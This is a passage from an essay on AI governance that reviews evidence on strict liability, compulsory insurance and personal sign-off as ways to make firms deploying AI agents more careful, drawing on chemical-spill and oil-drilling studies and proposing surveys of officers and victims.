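Some field evidence suggests that making firms pay changes how they behave. Austin and Alberini (2001), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied accidental releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. Some states had made polluters strictly liable and others had not, and the states changed their laws at different times. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less serious.

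However, this effect appeared only after they accounted for states not choosing their laws at random. If states with more hazardous industry are more likely to adopt strict liability, they may still have more spills afterwards, which makes the law look useless. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) had already found that states with strict liability tended to have more manufacturers, including more small ones. Correcting for this makes sense, but the result then depends on how well the researchers modelled the states' choices.

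Small firms responded differently. The 1998 paper links them to a disproportionate number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability. In another version of their later study, Alberini and Austin report signs that companies passed riskier work to smaller firms, which could not lose more than they owned. An AI company could do the same by having a small contractor run its most dangerous agents.

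In 2001, Texas tried to close this escape route for oil and gas producers by requiring them to buy insurance for damage that their own assets would not cover. Insurers based their prices on risk, judged partly from a firm's safety record, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that small producers then did much less environmental damage and produced less. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its harm to society may have outweighed its benefits.

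This is close to what Shavell's theory predicts for firms that cannot pay in full. But insurers do not always make firms safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that some have enforced safety codes and audited their customers, while others have underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged firms to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks compulsory insurance for leading AI developers should focus on catastrophes. Making developers liable does not guarantee more care either. They may pass the cost on through higher fees, and total investment in safety can then rise or fall, according to the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026).

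These findings may not hold for AI agents. Companies that handle chlorine know that it is dangerous, and a large spill is hard to miss, but a patient may never learn that software cancelled her medicine. A firm has less reason to fear paying for accidents that nobody traces to it. The studies are also about firms that pay money, so we can learn little from them about whether a director would take more care if she had agreed to be blamed.

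### Asking officers and victims

Nobody appears to have published the survey of serving officers that Champagne and Tonkens suggested. It would be easy to run if researchers described a particular weapon, its error rate and the penalty a signer could face. The answers might not be very reliable, because an officer who refuses on an anonymous form doesn't have to disappoint a superior or give up a promotion. Studying firms that already require someone to sign for each agent might be more informative. Researchers could count how many people refuse and record what changes they ask for before signing. If everyone signs and nothing changes, the signature probably isn't making anyone more careful.

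There also seems to be little direct evidence on how victims respond when someone who was not at fault takes responsibility. The participants in the 2026 experiments were onlookers, employees in imagined scenarios and people supervising a simulated drone. A study of victims could give everyone the same compensation, then compare those who received only the money with those who also heard from a director. It should also test whether victims respond differently if she accepted responsibility before the accident. Kiener would expect patients to value her answer even if they knew she had done nothing wrong. But some might take her apology as an admission of fault and become angrier than if she had stayed silent.
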